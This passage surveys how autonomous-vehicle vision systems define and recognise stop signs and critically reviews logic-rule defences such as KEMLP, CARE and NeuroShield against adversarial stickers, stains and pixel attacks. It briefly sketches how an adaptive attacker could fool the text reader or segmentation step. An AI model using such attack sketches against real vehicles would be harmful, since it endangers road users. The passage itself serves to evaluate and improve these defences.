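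The Convention also includes signs that resemble a stop sign but only warn that one is ahead. The normal advance warning is a give-way triangle above a panel with the word STOP and a distance. Switzerland and Liechtenstein have reserved the right to use the stop sign itself for this purpose, with the distance on a plate below it. A driver who halted at that sign would stop too early, even though it has the shape, colour and wording of a stop sign.

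| Sign | Octagon | Red | Word STOP | Must a driver stop there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon in English | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Octagon with PARE, as in much of South America | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Convention circle in English | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese triangle with Japanese wording | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blue octagon on private land | Yes | No | Yes | The owner expects it; the law varies |
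| Give-way triangle with STOP and a distance | No | In part | Yes | No |
| Octagon with a distance plate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Red comes closest to being necessary, since only the blue octagon lacks it, but it is far from sufficient because speed limit and give-way signs also have red borders. The octagon comes closest to being sufficient, because none of the Convention's other priority signs has eight sides and the distance plate is the only counterexample in the table. The word STOP is neither necessary nor sufficient. By these definitions, all three attributes are only typical of stop signs, although they may come much closer to a strict definition within one country.

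### A rule learned from two pictures

A designer can have a program learn a definition instead of writing one by hand. Inductive logic programming starts from a few positive and negative examples and a set of facts about each, then searches for a rule that covers as many positives and as few negatives as possible. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023) applied this method to stop signs in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*.

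Their software first turned each picture into facts. It removed the background, reduced noise and picked out areas of each colour. It then traced the outlines of those areas to find polygons such as octagons, and used a text reader named EasyOCR to find words and numbers. If a word shared at least three letters with STOP, the software recorded it as a close match for "stop".

For one stop sign, p1, and one 30 speed-limit sign, n1, this produced the following facts:

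| Stop sign p1 | Speed-limit sign n1 |
|---|---|
| `colour(p1, red)` | `colour(n1, red)` |
| `colour(p1, white)` | `colour(n1, white)` |
| `shape(p1, octagon)` | `shape(n1, circle)` |
| `has_word(p1, w1)` | `number(n1, d1)` |
| `closely_match(w1, stop)` | `digits(d1, 30)` |

The researchers gave such facts to two learning programs. Metagol needed only one stop sign and one other sign to reach 100 percent accuracy on the remaining unaltered pictures, while Aleph needed eight of each. Both arrived at the same rule:

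`traffic_sign(A, stop_sign) ← has_word(A, W), closely_match(W, stop)`

Under the learned rule, a sign is a stop sign if it has a word on it that closely matches "stop". The paper presents the method as using shape, colour and text, but the learned rule uses only text. "Octagon" would have separated p1 from n1 just as well. With so few examples, several rules fit equally well, and the learning program chooses between them according to its own preferences. Metagol fills in templates that its users supply, and the rule has the form of one of them: A relates to B if A relates to some C and C relates to B.

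Chaghazardi and colleagues then tried the rule on stop signs altered by RP2, which uses stickers, and by AdvCam, which disguises its changes as natural-looking stains. For comparison, they ran a neural classifier trained on the German GTSRB images.

| Test pictures | Neural classifier correct | Learned rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs | 100% | 100% |
| RP2, subtle version | 0% | 100% |
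| RP2, graffiti version | 0% | 100% |
| RP2, art version | 6.6% | 100% |
| AdvCam stains | 66.6% | 100% |

The same three researchers describe the unaltered pictures in *A Logic-based Compositional Generalisation Approach for Robust Traffic Sign Detection*, a workshop paper from the same year. They used ten stop signs, ten 45 speed-limit signs and ten others. When Aleph trained on eight stop signs and eight other signs, only four pictures were left for testing in each run. They repeated the random selection and averaged the results, but this did not add new kinds of sign.

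Neither paper gives the number of attacked pictures, but the percentages hint at small sets. One correct picture out of 15 would give 6.6 percent if the researchers cut off the remaining digits. For the AdvCam pictures, the neural classifier scored 66.6 percent in the first paper and 83.3 percent in the second, which would fit four and five correct out of six. If the sets were that small, a system could get a perfect score even if its true accuracy were well below 100 percent. A system that is right 82 percent of the time would get 15 independent pictures all correct about once in 20 attempts.

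The workshop paper also tested a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two pictures show the same kind of sign and so can train on very few examples. It scored 0 percent on the subtle and art versions of RP2, 35.9 percent on the graffiti version and 47.5 percent on AdvCam. These scores make it less likely that the larger classifier failed only because it had trained on different pictures. The learned rule more likely held up because its facts came from a text reader, since training on a handful of pictures was evidently not what protected it.

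### Running the learned rule by hand

A sign that reads PARE shares only the letter P with STOP. The software records the word but no close match, so the rule does not fire. ALTO, the word on Mexican stop signs, shares only T and O and is not a close match either. The workshop paper gives changes of language as a reason for combining attributes, yet its learned rule depends entirely on one English word. A designer could repair the rule by adding the fact that PARE also counts as a match. This would not require retraining, which is an advantage of this kind of system.

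Suppose leaves hide part of an English stop sign. If they hide one letter, three remain and the rule still works. The workshop paper mentions "stp" and "top" as accepted readings. If they hide any two letters, the rule fails even if the red octagon is perfectly clear, because the rule does not use it.

A bus-stop sign causes the opposite error. The text reader finds the word STOP, so the rule classifies the sign as a stop sign. The rule needs only one matching word and ignores any others. Ignoring other words does help with the graffiti version of RP2, in which stickers spell LOVE and HATE above and below STOP.

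The papers describe the matching test only as three letters in common with STOP. If the software simply counts shared letters, it would accept AIRPORT, which has three of them, and HOSPITAL, which has all four. Checking letter order and word length would exclude both, but not BUS STOP. The learned rule was fully accurate on the unaltered pictures, so none of the negative examples can have produced a matching word. A bus-stop sign among them would have forced the program to look for a better rule.

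### Why attribute rules might resist attacks

The case for attribute rules depends on four premises:

1. People identify a sign by its shape, colour and wording, not by exact pixel values.
2. If an altered sign is still clear to people, they can still make out those attributes.
3. Attribute detectors find the attributes whenever people can.
4. The rule gives the right answer when its facts are right.

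If all four premises hold, an alteration that does not mislead people cannot mislead the system. The first is plausible for familiar signs, though a driver abroad also relies on knowing which country the road is in. The second is nearly true by definition. The fourth is false for the learned rule, as the PARE and BUS STOP examples show, but a better rule could satisfy it.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and the experiment supports it less than the perfect scores suggest. RP2 and AdvCam were attacks on neural sign classifiers. Someone designing a sticker to make a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit 45" has no reason to disrupt a text reader. The rooftop tests on commercial cars showed that such attacks often fail on systems they weren't designed for, whether or not those systems use logical rules.

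A fairer test would use an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. EasyOCR is a neural network, so an attacker could tune stickers against it in much the same way. The attacker would need to spoil only two letters. If EasyOCR misread S as 5 and O as 0, both common errors in text recognition, the result would be "5T0P", which shares only two letters with STOP, so the rule would miss the sign. An attacker could also target the tool that removes the background, which relies on a neural network too, because cropping away part of the sign could remove the word.

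The other detectors fail for ordinary reasons. A colour detector that accepts a fixed range of reds can miss a faded sign or one lit by an orange street lamp. A branch across the edge of an octagon changes its outline, so a polygon finder may count nine sides. Identifying a sign by its attributes instead of directly from pixels replaces one recognition problem with several smaller ones, which are easier to inspect but can still produce errors.

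Another weakness of the scores is that every attacked picture showed a stop sign, so a rule that answered "stop sign" to every picture would also have scored 100 percent on all four attacked sets. The results therefore measure how often the rule misses a stop sign, but not how often it reports one that isn't there. The neural classifier also had a harder task, since it had to choose among 43 kinds of sign while the rule answered yes or no. The classifier's score of 0 percent is still a failure, but these differences make the gap between the two scores a poor estimate of how much safer the rule would be on a road.

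### Teaching the attributes to a network

The group's 2024 follow-up, *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, brings back shape and colour but leaves out wording. A neural network predicts the sign's type, shape and colour from each picture. Inductive logic programming supplies one rule for each of 11 sign types, such as "a no-passing sign is a red circle". Training penalises the network when its three predictions fit none of the rules.

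The calculation uses the network's own probabilities. Suppose that it gives 0.8 to "no-passing sign", 0.7 to "circle" and 0.9 to "red". One version multiplies the three and gets about 0.50, and the other takes the smallest, which is 0.70. The software does this for every rule, keeps the best result and subtracts it from one:

`penalty = 1 − (best agreement with any rule)`

The penalty is therefore about 0.50 in the first version and 0.30 in the second. Training adds it to the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions.

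The researchers used 1,650 training pictures, 150 of each type, and averaged accuracy over ten training runs. They tested stop signs altered by five methods, two of them versions of RP2. Both versions of the penalty improved accuracy under every attack, and the one that takes the smallest probability helped most. Its advantage was marginal on unaltered signs. Chaghazardi and colleagues present these results in charts without exact figures. The attacks again came from earlier work, so the improvement may not hold against an attack designed for the new network.

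The rule penalty depends more on whether the network's predictions are consistent than on whether they are correct. If the network is shown a stop sign but confidently predicts a no-passing sign, a circular shape and the colour red, the predictions agree with a rule and the penalty is almost zero. The ordinary penalty corrects this error during training, when the correct labels are available, but on the road there are no labels, and the rule penalty cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a correct answer.

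The no-passing rule also shows that an attribute can be sufficient among one set of signs but not another. In the group's first paper, the 30 speed-limit sign is a red circle too, so "red circle" can identify no-passing signs only if the system never has to consider speed-limit signs. Similarly, the word STOP was sufficient in the first study because its pictures included no bus stops.

### Requiring all three or any two

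A designer who wants to use all three attributes must decide how many the rule should require. Suppose that each detector finds its attribute on a real stop sign 95 percent of the time, and that the detectors fail independently. The chance that all three succeed is:

`0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857`

A strict rule therefore misses about one sign in seven, even though each detector misses only one in 20. If any two attributes are enough, the rule also succeeds in the three cases where exactly one detector fails:

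`0.857 + 3 × (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.993`

The lenient rule misses fewer than one sign in a hundred. It also accepts the PARE octagon, the Convention's circle and the blue octagon, all of which the strict rule rejects. The Japanese triangle still fails because it matches the definition only in being red.

The drawback is more false detections of stop signs. Suppose each detector also reports its attribute 5 percent of the time when the attribute is absent. The effect depends on what the object looks like.

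| Object in front of the car | Accepted if all three are required | Accepted if any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Real stop sign | 85.7% | 99.3% |
| Object with none of the attributes | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Red sign, neither octagonal nor marked STOP | 0.2% | 9.3% |
| Red sign marked STOP, not octagonal | 4.5% | 90.7% |

For an object with nothing in common with a stop sign, the lenient rule makes 58 times as many errors, but they are still rare. Red-bordered speed limits are a bigger problem, because they are common and the rule now needs only one false detection to accept them. The last row covers the Convention's advance warning sign, the triangle with a STOP panel. The lenient rule accepts it nine times in ten with all the detectors working as intended. Better detectors would make the rule accept it more often, because the sign has two of the three attributes.

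Under the lenient rule, an attacker must defeat two detectors instead of one to hide a stop sign with stickers, but needs to imitate only two attributes instead of three to forge one.

The detectors' failures, like failures on successive images of one sign, are probably not independent, because darkness, glare and distance tend to affect all the detectors together. If all three always failed on the same 5 percent of signs, both rules would find the other 95 percent.

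The software in the 2023 studies has a more specific dependence, because it looks for shapes inside the areas of colour it has already found. Suppose that missing the red always means missing the octagon too. With colour lost, at most the word remains, and one attribute is not enough. The lenient rule then succeeds only if the software finds the red and at least one of the others:

`0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.948`

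Here 0.95 is the octagon detector's success rate once it has a red area to work on. The result is slightly worse than the 95 percent the text reader would achieve alone. A designer therefore has to check whether the software obtains the attributes separately before counting them as separate evidence. Giving the attributes different weights does not remove this problem.

### Adding the country to the rule

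Loosening the definition is one way to admit foreign signs. Another is to keep it strict but let it vary from country to country:

`stop_sign(S) ← in_country(C), stop_form(C, Shape, Colour, Word), shape(S, Shape), colour(S, Colour), wording(S, Word)`

The second condition looks up the local design in a table, with entries such as these:

`stop_form(chile, octagon, red, pare)`

`stop_form(japan, triangle, red, tomare)`

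*Tomare* is Japanese for "stop", written in Latin letters. These entries let the rule accept PARE in Chile without accepting every red octagon. To add a country, someone writes a new line instead of collecting thousands of pictures.

The country can matter even when a sign is fully visible. The facts in the 2023 studies record which colours appear on a sign, but not where. A Japanese stop sign and the Convention's give-way sign are therefore both recorded as red, white and triangular. If the text reader fails, the system cannot distinguish them from these facts, although only the stop sign requires a halt. Recording where the colours appear could separate them, since the Japanese sign is solid red and the give-way sign has only a red border. Without that detail, the system needs the car's location to do so.

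The car can usually get `in_country` from satellite positioning and a map, but it could look up the wrong entry if it is near a border or its map is out of date. For example, San Marino, which lies entirely inside Italy, has designated the circular stop sign, while Italy has designated the octagonal one.

The table may also need more than one entry per country, because the Convention lets a country use English or its own language. It needs upkeep too, because a country may change its designation by notifying the UN, and old signs can remain standing after a new design is introduced. The UN record also lists a May 2025 proposal to amend the Convention. No national table will include the blue octagon on a private road, because the road's owner did not follow the national design.

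Neural networks have the same problem, but it is harder to see. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) examined how a network trained on one country's signs performs on another's. It compared the current Austrian and German designs and a proposed new Austrian one across 24 kinds of prohibitory and warning signs, which did not include stop signs.

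To isolate the effect of the design, the researchers pasted each pictogram into the same photographs of signs, then added identical rain, blur and other damage to all three versions. The resulting 756,000 pictures differed across designs only in the pictogram. Four of the 24 kinds of sign do not exist in Germany, so the researchers assembled or borrowed pictograms for them.

| Design in training | Design in testing | Correct |
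|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | Current Austrian | 98.9% |
| German | German | 98.9% |
| Current Austrian | German | 83.9% |
| German | Current Austrian | 82.0% |
| Current Austrian | New Austrian | 80.2% |
| German | New Austrian | 77.4% |
| New Austrian | German | 75.3% |

A few kinds of sign caused much of the loss. The network trained on German designs recognised only 1.13 percent of the current Austrian signs for trucks with trailers, and often mistook them for signs about trucks alone. The German pictogram shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Maletzky and colleagues suspect that the network relied on the front of the truck, but caution that their method can't establish this.

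The network trained on current Austrian signs did worse on Austria's own proposed design than on Germany's. A condition that names only the country would not distinguish Austria's current and proposed designs, and both could stand on Austrian roads while one replaced the other. The table would need an entry for each design in use, and someone would have to know which differences to record. The difference between PARE and STOP is easy to record, but few people would think to note how much of a truck is visible.

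The figures probably overstate the risk for commercial systems, because Maletzky and colleagues deliberately used one design at a time, while commercial developers usually train on signs from many countries. The risk may also be lower for stop signs than for the signs they tested. Their networks made little use of a sign's outline, since many signs share the same circle or triangle. An octagon is much more distinctive, so learning it would help a network identify a stop sign, and the shape usually stays the same when the word changes from one country to the next.

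## Using rules to check a classifier

A designer can use rules about attributes to check a neural classifier rather than replace it. If the classifier reports a speed limit but another detector finds an octagon, at least one of them is wrong. The system then has to decide which output to use.

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) proposed resolving such conflicts with a weighted vote. The system, KEMLP, has one main classifier and smaller detectors that each look for one piece of evidence, such as an octagonal border. A logical rule connects each detector to the answer.

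### Permissive and preventive rules

In a permissive rule, the evidence is sufficient for a stop sign. In a preventive rule, which the paper calls "preventative", the evidence is necessary. Here is one of each:

`stop_sign(S) ← wording(S, stop)`

`colour(S, red) ← stop_sign(S)`

The first rule means anything with the word STOP is a stop sign, and the second means every stop sign is red. Both are false as strict rules, because bus-stop signs carry the word and a few stop signs are blue. KEMLP therefore gives each rule a weight, so breaking a rule counts against an answer but doesn't rule it out.

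The system compares two possible answers, "stop sign" and "not a stop sign". Each answer earns the classifier's weight if the classifier agrees with it, plus the weight of every rule it satisfies. The score is the total for "stop sign" minus the total for "not a stop sign":

`score = b + c(2m − 1) + Σ pᵢsᵢ − Σ rⱼ(1 − sⱼ)`

Here m is 1 if the classifier reports a stop sign and 0 if it does not, and c is the classifier's weight. Each s is 1 if a detector finds its evidence and 0 if it does not. The permissive rules have weights p, the preventive rules have weights r, and b is a bias, a fixed number added to every score. A standard function turns the score into a probability:

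`probability of a stop sign = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))`

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a positive score favours the stop sign.

The two kinds of rule enter the formula differently because an "if A, then B" statement is false only when A is true and B is false. If the text reader finds no word, both answers satisfy the permissive rule, because that rule applies only to signs with the word. The rule then adds the same weight to both totals, and this weight cancels when the system subtracts one total from the other.

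Suppose the colour detector finds no red. "Stop sign" then breaks the preventive rule, while "not a stop sign" satisfies it and gains its weight, so the score falls by that amount. If the detector does find red, both answers satisfy the rule and the weight cancels out.

| Rule | Detector finds the evidence | Detector finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Adds its weight to the score | No effect |
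| Preventive | No effect | Subtracts its weight from the score |

The table leaves out the bias, which the system learns in training along with the weights. Suppose a text reader finds the word on 60 percent of stop signs and 1 percent of other signs. By the rules of probability, finding the word should add ln(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1, to the score, and not finding it should add ln(0.40/0.99), or about −0.9. The weight is always the difference between finding the evidence and not finding it, so the formula can reproduce both numbers with a weight of 5.0 and a contribution of −0.9 to the bias. In a trained system, a permissive detector that finds nothing can therefore still count slightly against the sign.

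### Leaves over the lettering

The choice between a permissive and a preventive rule matters most when part of a sign is hidden. In this example, the classifier has a weight of 2, the wording rule has a weight of 1.5, and the bias is zero. The last two columns show the probability of a stop sign with a permissive wording rule and with a preventive one.

| Situation | Classifier reports | Word found | Permissive | Preventive |
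|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | Stop sign | Yes | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Leaves hide the word | Stop sign | No | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Leaves hide the word and mislead the classifier | Something else | No | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Stickers make a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign to the classifier | Stop sign | No | 0.88 | 0.62 |

With the permissive rule, the leaves remove some support but add no evidence against the sign, so the probability stays at 0.88. With the preventive rule, the probability drops to 0.62, and a weight above 2 would lower it below 0.5. The system would then reject a stop sign that its classifier had recognised correctly.

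The permissive rule does not fully solve occlusion either. When the leaves mislead the classifier as well, the rule does not help and the probability falls to 0.12. It also does not stop the altered speed-limit sign, which scores 0.88.

The stop sign obscured by leaves and the altered speed-limit sign get the same probability under either rule because the formula receives the same inputs for both. A detector in KEMLP outputs 1 or 0, and 0 can mean either that the sign lacks the word it looks for or that something is blocking the view. Any preventive weight high enough to reject the altered sign will therefore also reject the stop sign.

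A designer can reduce the harm by choosing preventive evidence that is hard to hide. Leaves over the lower half of a stop sign may hide the word but are unlikely to hide all the red. Evidence that is easy to hide, such as small lettering, is safer in a permissive rule.

### A genuine blue stop sign

Atypical signs create a related problem even in perfect visibility. Consider one of the blue stop signs found on private property in Hawaii. Suppose the classifier recognises it and contributes 2, and the text reader finds STOP and contributes 1.5. The sign fails a preventive rule that requires red. If that rule has a weight of 1, the result is:

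`score = 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, probability ≈ 0.92`

If the colour rule has a weight of 4, the result is:

`score = 2 + 1.5 − 4 = −0.5, probability ≈ 0.38`

With the same sign and the same detectors, the system accepts the sign when the colour weight is below 3.5 and rejects it when the weight is higher.

A designer might want the higher weight to catch attacks. Suppose someone puts stickers on a blue information sign, so that the classifier reports a stop sign and the text reader finds STOP. The inputs are again 2, 1.5 and a failed colour requirement. The rules reject this forgery only if the colour weight is above 3.5, but then they also reject the genuine blue stop sign.

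Adding a detector for octagons could separate the genuine sign from a rectangular forgery. If its permissive rule has a weight of 1, the genuine sign reaches 0.62 even with a colour weight of 4, while the forgery stays at 0.38. A forger could defeat this too by cutting the sign into an octagon.

KEMLP learns its weights from examples, and this can make the problem worse. In the simplest version of the model, with one fixed set of error rates, the weight of a preventive rule depends on two numbers. Let u be the share of other signs on which the detector finds no red, and v the share of stop signs on which it finds no red:

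`weight = ln( u(1 − v) / (v(1 − u)) )`

Suppose 60 percent of signs other than stop signs lack red. If the detector finds no red on one stop sign in 1,000, the colour rule's weight is about 7.3. If it finds none on one in 20, the weight is about 3.3. A training set with almost no blue stop signs therefore gives the colour rule enough weight to overrule both the classifier and the text reader. That weight is right for the training set but too high for a road with many blue stop signs.

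### What the theorem guarantees

Gürel and colleagues prove two results about the average of a system's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on attacked ones. If the detectors are informative enough, adding more of them brings this average close to 100 percent, and the error falls exponentially. The whole system also always has a higher average than the main classifier alone, provided the detectors are good enough relative to that classifier.

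Both results assume that the classifier and the detectors err independently of one another once the sign's true class and the presence or absence of an attack are fixed.

The paper works out a simple case in which the classifier is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on attacked ones. There are n permissive and n preventive rules, and every detector has the same quality. Let t be the rate at which a detector correctly speaks up, by finding sufficient evidence on a stop sign or missing necessary evidence on another sign. Let f be the rate at which it does so wrongly. Then:

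`average accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−2n(t − f)²)`

If t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, one rule of each kind guarantees at least 72 percent and three guarantee at least 98 percent.

The independence assumption is most plausible when an attacker has designed a sticker for one network and knows nothing about the others. It fails in darkness, as it does for the attribute detectors described earlier, and the guarantee then does not hold, however large n is.

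The theorem also does not explain the results of the paper's own experiments, which use only one permissive and one preventive rule for each type of sign. In the sticker test below, the plain classifier's average accuracy is 52.5 percent. At that accuracy, the theorem's condition for a guaranteed improvement requires five rules of each kind, even if every detector is flawless. The system can improve without meeting this condition, but the evidence for that improvement has to come from the tests.

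### The road-sign experiments

Gürel and colleagues used 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images of 12 sign types from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 types. They chose types that look very different from each other, partly because writing rules for all 43 would have taken a lot of work. For some tests, they replaced the German stop signs with American ones.

The system first separates the sign from its background with GrabCut, an older image-processing method that doesn't use a neural network. It then isolates the sign's border and contents. Small neural networks each look for one feature, such as an octagonal border, an arrow or a number. The two rules for the stop sign make an octagonal border both sufficient and necessary. Neither rule uses the colour red or the word STOP, so a blue octagon would satisfy both if the border detector still recognised it.

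The researchers trained the permissive detectors to avoid false alarms and the preventive ones to avoid misses. This fits the formula, in which a permissive detector can only do harm by reporting evidence that isn't there, and a preventive one by missing evidence that is.

The sticker test used 40 pictures of stop signs with RP2 stickers added digitally. The plain classifier recognised two of the signs (5 percent). With the rules, the system recognised 35 (87.5 percent), as well as every sign without stickers.

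Another defence, training the classifier on pictures with small rectangular patches, did about as well without any rules. This classifier recognised 36 of the 40 altered signs but missed two of the 40 unaltered ones. Adding the rules to it brought both scores to 100 percent. The rules are therefore a useful addition to this kind of training, but the sticker test does not show that they work better than the training.

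The other tests covered all 12 types of sign. In the pixel attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error. It keeps the total change to each pixel value within a limit, which the table gives in brightness steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Test images | Plain classifier correct | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.38% | 98.28% |
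| PGD attack, up to 4 steps | 67.31% | 85.39% |
| PGD attack, up to 8 steps | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| PGD attack, up to 16 steps | 13.50% | 48.89% |
| PGD attack, up to 32 steps | 3.63% | 26.13% |
| Fog pattern designed to fool the classifier | 59.65% | 76.95% |
| Ordinary simulated fog | 76.23% | 78.14% |
| Altered contrast | 57.61% | 72.43% |
| Altered brightness | 85.52% | 89.58% |

The rules lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on unaltered images and raised it by between 18 and 35 points under the PGD attacks. At the strongest attack setting, the system still misclassified almost three out of four images.

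The rules improved accuracy by 17.3 points when the researchers designed the fog to fool the main classifier, but by only 1.9 points when the fog was not designed to fool anything. This may be because ordinary fog affects the detectors as well as the classifier, while designed fog mainly affects its target. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of fog differed in strength and the researchers used different weights for them.

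The way the weights were chosen is another reason to treat the figures with caution. The classifier is almost perfect on unaltered images, so training on those alone would give it nearly all the weight and make the rules irrelevant. Gürel and colleagues therefore added artificial training examples in which they randomly flipped the classifier's answer. They tried 11 settings for the share of these examples, from none to all, and reported the best results. In the table above, the best setting was 80 percent for the PGD and designed-fog attacks, 40 percent for the stickers, and 20 percent for ordinary fog, contrast and brightness. A car would have to use one setting without knowing which of these it would meet. The researchers also tested a fixed setting of 50 percent and found consistent improvements, so the gains probably do not come only from choosing the best setting.

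### An early test of rules in bad weather

Another 2021 study, *Plants Don't Walk on the Street* by Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, had more encouraging results in fog, partly because of its design. The researchers, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and Volkswagen, used weighted common-sense rules to correct a network that assigns every pixel to a class, such as road or pedestrian. One rule raised the estimated probability that an object was a pedestrian if it stood on a pavement. Others identified traffic signs from combinations of colours.

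The researchers added simulated fog, frost, snow and brightness to images from Audi's driving data. The network's scores fell sharply, while the rules' scores hardly changed. However, the rules used human labels for the location of every object, and these changes did not affect the labels. A real car would have to find the objects under the same conditions.

Snow and brightness increased the rules' confidence about traffic signs, because both add white to an image and white was one of the colours the rules used as evidence. In KEMLP's terms, the added white was false evidence that triggered a permissive rule.

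### Attacks on the rules themselves

An adaptive attacker would try to fool the detectors as well as the classifier. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is difficult because the attacker has to fool several networks with the same change to the image and make their wrong answers consistent with the rules. *CARE* is a follow-up to KEMLP and shares two of its authors.

The argument works only if no single detector can decide the outcome. In the earlier example where the colour rule has a weight of 4, an ordinary red stop sign has a score of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and a probability of 0.97. An attacker who makes only the colour detector fail, for instance with coloured light, reduces the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. The system then rejects the sign, even though the classifier and the text reader are still right.

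A heavy permissive rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose the wording rule has a weight of 4 and the classifier correctly reports no stop sign. If the rule's detector falsely reads the word STOP, the score is −2 + 4 = 2, which gives a stop sign a probability of 0.88. A rule that can correct the classifier's mistakes can also overrule it when the rule's own detector is wrong. Spreading the weight over several detectors makes an attack harder if they do not depend on the same early step. In KEMLP, the border and content detectors all use the outline from GrabCut, so an image that makes GrabCut fail could disable them together.

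Gürel and colleagues did not test an attack on the complete system with full knowledge of its parts. Standard attacks such as PGD calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer, and GrabCut does not allow that calculation. They tried three substitutes:

- They attacked the main classifier directly.
- They trained a copy of the main classifier and attacked the copy.
- They trained an ordinary neural network to imitate the whole system's answers, attacked the imitation and used the resulting images on the real system.

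The attack on the imitation comes closest to an adaptive attack. With changes of up to 8 steps, the system classified 76.18 percent of the images correctly, compared with 60.52 percent for the plain classifier. The direct attack on the main classifier had reduced the system's accuracy further, to 71.76 percent. The two tests used different weights, but the attack on the imitation does not appear to have been stronger. An ordinary network can learn to give the same answers as the system without sharing its weaknesses.

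The researchers anticipated the objection that the system only seems robust because attackers cannot use it to calculate which image changes would fool it. Many earlier defences failed once attackers found a way around this obstacle. The researchers reply that the rules also helped against attacks developed on copies, which need no calculation through the real system. This is a fair reply to the narrow objection, but it leaves open how the system would perform against someone who attacked GrabCut or trained stickers on the border detectors directly.

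### Certificates instead of attack tests

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks have beaten most defences that rely on tests alone. They therefore looked for a certificate that holds against every attack within a stated limit, including one by someone who knows the rules.

Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image cannot overturn it. With noise of strength σ, the certified radius is:

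`radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))`

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The radius limits the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The rules helped much less with traffic signs than with pictures of animals. At a radius of 0.4, the share of GTSRB sign images that were both correctly classified and certified rose from 83.3 percent with the best earlier method to 84.4 percent with the rules. For pictures of animals, the share rose from 36.0 to 61.8 percent at a radius of 2.0. The earlier method already scored high on signs, so there was less room for improvement.

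A radius of 0.4 is also too small for stickers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single value by 0.4 reaches the limit, and a sticker changes hundreds of values by more than that. The certificate is valid against adaptive attackers only if their changes are very faint.

*COLEP* (2024) applies a certificate to a set of possible labels instead of a single label. It produces the set by combining conformal prediction with 28 rules about the shape, border colour and content of German signs. In the paper's tests, the target was for the set to contain the correct label 90 percent of the time. This approach could suit a partly hidden sign, because the system can keep both "stop sign" and "no entry" as possibilities, but the planner would still need a way to choose an action when there are two labels.

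### Rules that act only during training

The systems above apply their rules every time they classify a sign. *NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, January 2026) uses rules only to train its network. Like the 2024 network of Chaghazardi and colleagues, this network predicts a sign's attributes as well as its type, but here the penalty applies when the network assigns high confidence to a type but not to the attributes that should go with it.

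The penalty multiplies the probabilities of the expected attributes and divides the result by the probability of the sign type. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to "stop sign", 0.9 to "octagon", 0.8 to "red" and 0.9 to the expected category. If all attributes have equal importance, the agreement is:

`(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.72`

The penalty is −ln(0.72), or 0.33. If the probability of "octagon" drops to 0.2, agreement falls to 0.16 and the penalty rises to 1.83. During training, the software gives more weight to attributes the network often gets wrong.

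The researchers combined this with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images. They used all 43 sign types in GTSRB and allowed attacks to change each pixel value by up to 8. Besides PGD, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step and is usually weaker.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
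| Plain network | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules alone | 97.90% | 38.30% | 19.90% |
| FGSM training alone | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM training and rules | 98.20% | 63.10% | 42.68% |
| PGD training alone | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD training and rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.00% |

The rules alone reduced the network's accuracy under the PGD attack from 25.5 to 19.9 percent. Chaghazardi and colleagues had found that a similar penalty without adversarial training improved accuracy on altered stop signs. The attacks may explain the difference, since Chaghazardi and colleagues took theirs from earlier work, while PGD uses the network it is attacking. If so, a network can learn to give consistent answers and still be easily fooled by an attacker who has access to it.

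The main claim in *NeuroShield* is that adding rules to PGD training raises accuracy under attack from 38.65 to 56.00 percent. But the network trained with PGD alone recognised only 4.5 percent of unaltered images, so it was useless as a sign classifier. A thorough attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged, yet this network's accuracy was more than eight times as high under attack. For a related network with the same problem, Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that strong attacks during training distorted how it represented unaltered images. A fault in the training or testing of the baseline seems at least as likely.

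The two networks trained with FGSM are a better comparison because both did well on unaltered images. With these networks, the rules improved accuracy by 18.1 points under FGSM, the attack used in training, and by 7.7 points under PGD. This suggests that the rules help, but less against an unfamiliar attack than the headline comparison implies. The paper does not test stickers, leaves or any other physical change to a sign.

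If the rules are used only in training, no colour rule can reject a blue stop sign on the road. But the network may still have learned to require red, because training penalised it whenever it was confident that a sign was a stop sign but not that the sign was red. An engineer who wanted to relax that requirement for Hawaii would then have to retrain the network instead of lowering the rule's weight.

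## Exceptions to the duty to stop

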